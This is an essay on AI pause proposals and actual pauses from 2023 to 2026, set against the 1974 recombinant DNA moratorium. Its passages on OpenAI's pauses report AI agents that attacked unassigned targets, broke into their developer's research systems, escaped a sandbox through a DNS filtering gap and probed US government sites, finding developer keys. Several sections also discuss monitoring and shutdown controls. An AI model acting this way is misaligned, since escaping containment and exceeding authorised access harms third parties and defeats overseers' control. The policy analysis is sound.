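The difference Gibbons describes causes a practical problem even for reporting accidents. A private company would usually be the first to know that its model had escaped control, and it would have to tell Washington before Washington could tell Beijing. The California and New York laws give companies days to report, and the reports go to state officials. But the experts who proposed a hotline were worried about governments with only minutes to decide whether they were under attack.

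## Calls to pause AI development and pauses carried out, 2023–2026

Most of these promises left companies free to keep training more capable models. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which had organised the 2017 Asilomar meeting, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 the week before. FLI wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", to include every major developer, and to be imposed by governments if the companies could not arrange it quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules that outsiders could audit.

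According to Quartz, more than 10,000 people signed FLI's letter that March, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The signatories cited FLI's own Asilomar AI Principles and gave human cloning and gain-of-function research as examples of work that society had halted. The 1974 moratorium would have been a closer precedent, but Paul Berg's co-signers were the people who would have to stop, whereas the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the 2023 letter.

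In the next six months, no leading company announced a pause. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so it may have met the letter's terms without accepting them. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, a rival to GPT-4. In July Musk launched a new competitor, xAI. Nobody released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 during the six months, but that was because such models took a long time to build.

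Some of the work that FLI had planned for the pause happened anyway, though the companies wrote the rules themselves and were still competing as they did so. Seven companies made their commitments to the White House in July, and Anthropic published its safety framework three days before the proposed six months ended.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because nobody would have known what to do with the time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a fair point about alignment research, but governments could have used six months to write laws, and companies could have used the time to secure their model weights. By 2025, most companies had given no public evidence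 of doing so.

On 22 October 2025, FLI went further and published a short statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry and Meghan, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice, and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The statement later passed 100,000 signatures, but the heads of the leading AI companies again did not sign. It set no end date and no test for either condition, so it was closer to a ban than to the biologists' seven-month pause.

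### A letter from inside the companies, July 2026

The next appeal, which asked the US for a way to pace AI, came from people who would have to slow down themselves. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported on 28 July that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed it. The number of signatories later rose to 1,171. They included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao.

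*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) said that companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It did not ask for a pause, but asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing such work, because the tools did not yet exist and each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. One such tool might be a way to confirm from outside whether a rival's data centre is training a large model.

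The letter's signatories resemble those of Berg's letter, but Berg's group put off its own experiments, while these signatories made no commitments. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added a comment that he would like laboratories to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction" that no company would stop unilaterally.

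### OpenAI's first pause

OpenAI did stop some of its own work that summer. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" critical cyberattack capabilities in Astra, its next model. At the critical level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development too.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August, cites Astra and the break-in at Hugging Face as reasons for concern. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*, reports that the pause was partial. According to Axios, it covered some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and lasted two weeks. The Associated Press dates the first halt to July, just after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so the company may have stopped some work before announcing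 the pause.

By 1 September OpenAI had tested Astra further and decided that it met the critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and went ahead with the release. The pause had served its purpose under the framework, which was to delay the model until the company judged its precautions adequate.

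### Amodei's call in September

On 9 September, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* that Pachocki thought laboratories might need to slow development as AI took over more research and monitoring became less reliable. A few days later, Amodei called publicly for a slowdown. He said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also cited the Hugging Face incident, in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

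Amodei proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time to improve alignment.

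Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed him, according to White in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. Hassabis called the direction correct but thought parts of the plan needed more work. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported independent evaluators but wanted companies to spread AI's benefits faster, and said AI "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities". A spokesman for China's foreign ministry accused American companies of "fearmongering" and said China had no plans to slow down.

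### OpenAI's second pause, 20 September to 1 October

The next pause followed an accident at OpenAI, which was training an agent to search a stored copy of the web without access to the live internet. On 20 September, the agent found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, which translates website names into network addresses, and used the gap to reach a public chatbot. According to Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI Again Pauses Frontier Model Training* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later.

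In its safety case for the training, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, but the second seems to have held. OpenAI stopped the affected run, then all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's two conditions for resuming, which were to verify that it had closed the gap and to do more red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses.

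Customers could still use ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services. The company decided never to restart the affected run. The training had already penalised escapes of this kind, so OpenAI planned a new run with further measures to keep the model on task.

OpenAI announced the wider halt on 25 September, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes how the company's agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites in these incidents. In one case they found developer keys for government data, though they collected only public information. The company warned that it would probably have to "hit pause" again.

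The pause ended on 1 October. Three weeks later, OpenAI said it had resumed training with tighter security and no internet access (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). In its November post on managing risk, it added that a central system could now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. The conditions for resuming were clear, but OpenAI both set them and decided when it had met them.

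Anthropic made a smaller change after its own models broke out of their test environments. Beijing Business Today reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, froze the settings of some training environments and paused non-essential training.

### A waiting period in place of a pause

On 30 November Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. He wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits were great, and he believed companies could build it safely. He wanted a speed limit on AI that improves AI instead.

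A company that finished a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor to keep the chain reaction under control. The comparison is only an image, since reactor operators have no waiting period to copy.

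Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, so investors apparently did not expect these measures to cost the company much.

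Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates the median delay the measures would cause for two milestones, the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Measure | Lifland | Gould and Bostock |
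|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks for AI research, 4 weeks for white-collar work | 37 days |
| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months for AI research, 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |
| One six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities, probably a slight underestimate | Not estimated |

The rule applies to each new generation of models, so the total delay can be longer than a single wait. But a company does not lose all of each wait, because its researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. For example, six generations with a 14-day wait each would add 84 days if research stopped completely, more than twice Gould and Bostock's figure of 37 days.

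Both estimates rely on a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they do not independently confirm each other, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is wide. Still, about four months is much shorter than the year or two that Amodei wanted in September. A wait of 60 to 90 days would be useful mainly as a start that an agency could build on.

### Why a company could stop and the field could not

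OpenAI's managers knew where all the relevant runs were and could order them to stop. The company also stood to gain directly from stopping. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts that the company's models had broken into parts of its own research systems during the Hugging Face incident. The second pause lasted 11 days, and customers kept paying throughout. If a leading developer were a few months ahead, a pause of that length would use up only a small part of its lead, but a pause of a year or two would use up all of it.

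*Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety* (Fountain, 2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, treats a wider slowdown as a collective-action problem, in which nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does. A company that stops bears the lost time alone but shares the added safety with the whole world.

If companies sincerely prefer a general slowdown to a race, each needs only reliable evidence that the others have slowed. If each would rather race ahead while the others wait, each must also face a penalty for cheating. The support for Amodei in September suggests that companies would prefer a general slowdown, as does the condition in Anthropic's policy that it will match its rivals' precautions if they are all adequate. But Musk signed the 2023 letter and launched a competing laboratory less than four months later, so a sensible agreement would include penalties.

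A company that wants to coordinate also faces a legal obstacle that Berg's group, which could simply publish a letter, did not. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit production.

### The conditions of 1974 and 2026

| Condition | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | AI, 2026 |
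|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | A small field, in which newcomers needed materials from the signatories | A handful of leading companies, with Chinese ones some months behind |
| Money | Mostly grants from NIH | The companies' own revenue and investors |
| Foreign rivals | European biologists, some resentful, who took part anyway | Chinese companies, whose government refuses to slow down |
| Verification | No inspections, but much of the work became known to colleagues | Closed laboratories, with embedded evaluators in two companies |
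| Question for the halt | Which experiments were dangerous, and what containment they needed | For OpenAI's second pause, whether it had fixed a gap; for the whole field, how to make far more capable AI safe |

AI compares best on the number of actors. Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, and the work needs large data centres full of advanced chips, which are harder to hide than bacterial cultures. If the number of actors were decisive, a moratorium on AI might be easier to arrange than the one in 1974.

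Money is a greater obstacle. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that most scientists doing recombinant DNA research in the 1970s had worked in public institutions and so could get together and voice their opinions, but that many issues in science and technology were now "beset by economic self-interest". Quartz applied his point to AI, whose scientists mostly work for private companies. The biologists who paused kept their salaries and could expect their main funder to support the result, whereas an AI company that pauses still has to pay for its chips and may lose customers.

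The biologists also had no enemy who would gain from their restraint, whereas Chinese companies would gain from an American pause. China's government has ruled out joining one. The American and Chinese governments agreed in September to warn each other about incidents, but these warnings would not show whether either country was still training models.

Verification was also weak in 1974, but a single breach would not have undone the moratorium. An AI company that secretly kept working might use its new model to build the next one faster, so a few months of undetected work could give it a lasting lead. A pause in AI therefore needs much better verification than the biologists had. Amodei wants evaluators embedded in AI companies to provide it, but at the end of 2026 only Anthropic and OpenAI had announced such arrangements, and no comparable evaluator was working in a Chinese company.

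The greatest difference may be the question that people would have to answer during the halt. The Asilomar scientists only had to decide what containment would be prudent for the time being. OpenAI also had a narrow question in September and answered it within two weeks. For the field as a whole, there is no agreement on what evidence would show that a much more capable model is safe. Estimates of the time needed range from the six months in FLI's letter to the "many years" in Lifland's article. Companies are unlikely to accept a halt if they cannot tell what would end it.

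### Who gains from a slowdown

President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, telling reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China "by a lot". Amodei uses a milder form of the same argument against a general pause. On shorter delays, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he replies that America's advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that the government has other ways to slow China. Amodei supports three bills to slow China, including one on chip security.

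Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the same lead. He thinks it is far too short for the years of work that safety requires, so the United States needs an agreement with China and should pause AI research now, partly to show that it is serious. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland's plan takes more seriously than Amodei's how long safety work will take, but it depends on a Chinese response that nobody can predict. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, more bluntly compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow down a little when the only safe course is to stop.

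Other critics think the leading companies want rules to protect themselves. Axios reported that David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies subject to the rules would shape them for their own benefit. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes a similar case but is friendlier to regulation. Karpf accepts that Amodei's fears are sincere but argues that every proposal in the September essay benefits Anthropic, which wants governments to require the testing it already does. He also points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public.

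Amodei has partly answered this charge. He wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, and he says that a company that obeys a federal law should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. Companies looking for protection rarely ask for either. The objection also applies to some of his proposals more than others. A large company can pay for audits and evaluators more easily than a small one, but a waiting period hurts the leader most, because it has the best model to hold back while its rivals catch up.

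Karpf also objects that AI companies should not decide how to regulate themselves. He expects embedded evaluators, who lack the government backing of bank supervisors, to end up working for the industry or outmatched by it. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies responsible for harm.

Science for the People made the same complaint about the biologists in 1975. AI executives can reply that they have asked for legislation, which the biologists hoped to avoid. OpenAI wants governments to combine incentives and monitoring with action by the companies, and has promised detailed proposals on pacing. But Congress had not passed such a law by early December, and Terry reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) that Amodei's latest plan had "met with a chilly reception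 outside Anthropic". Each company still decides for itself when to pause and resume.
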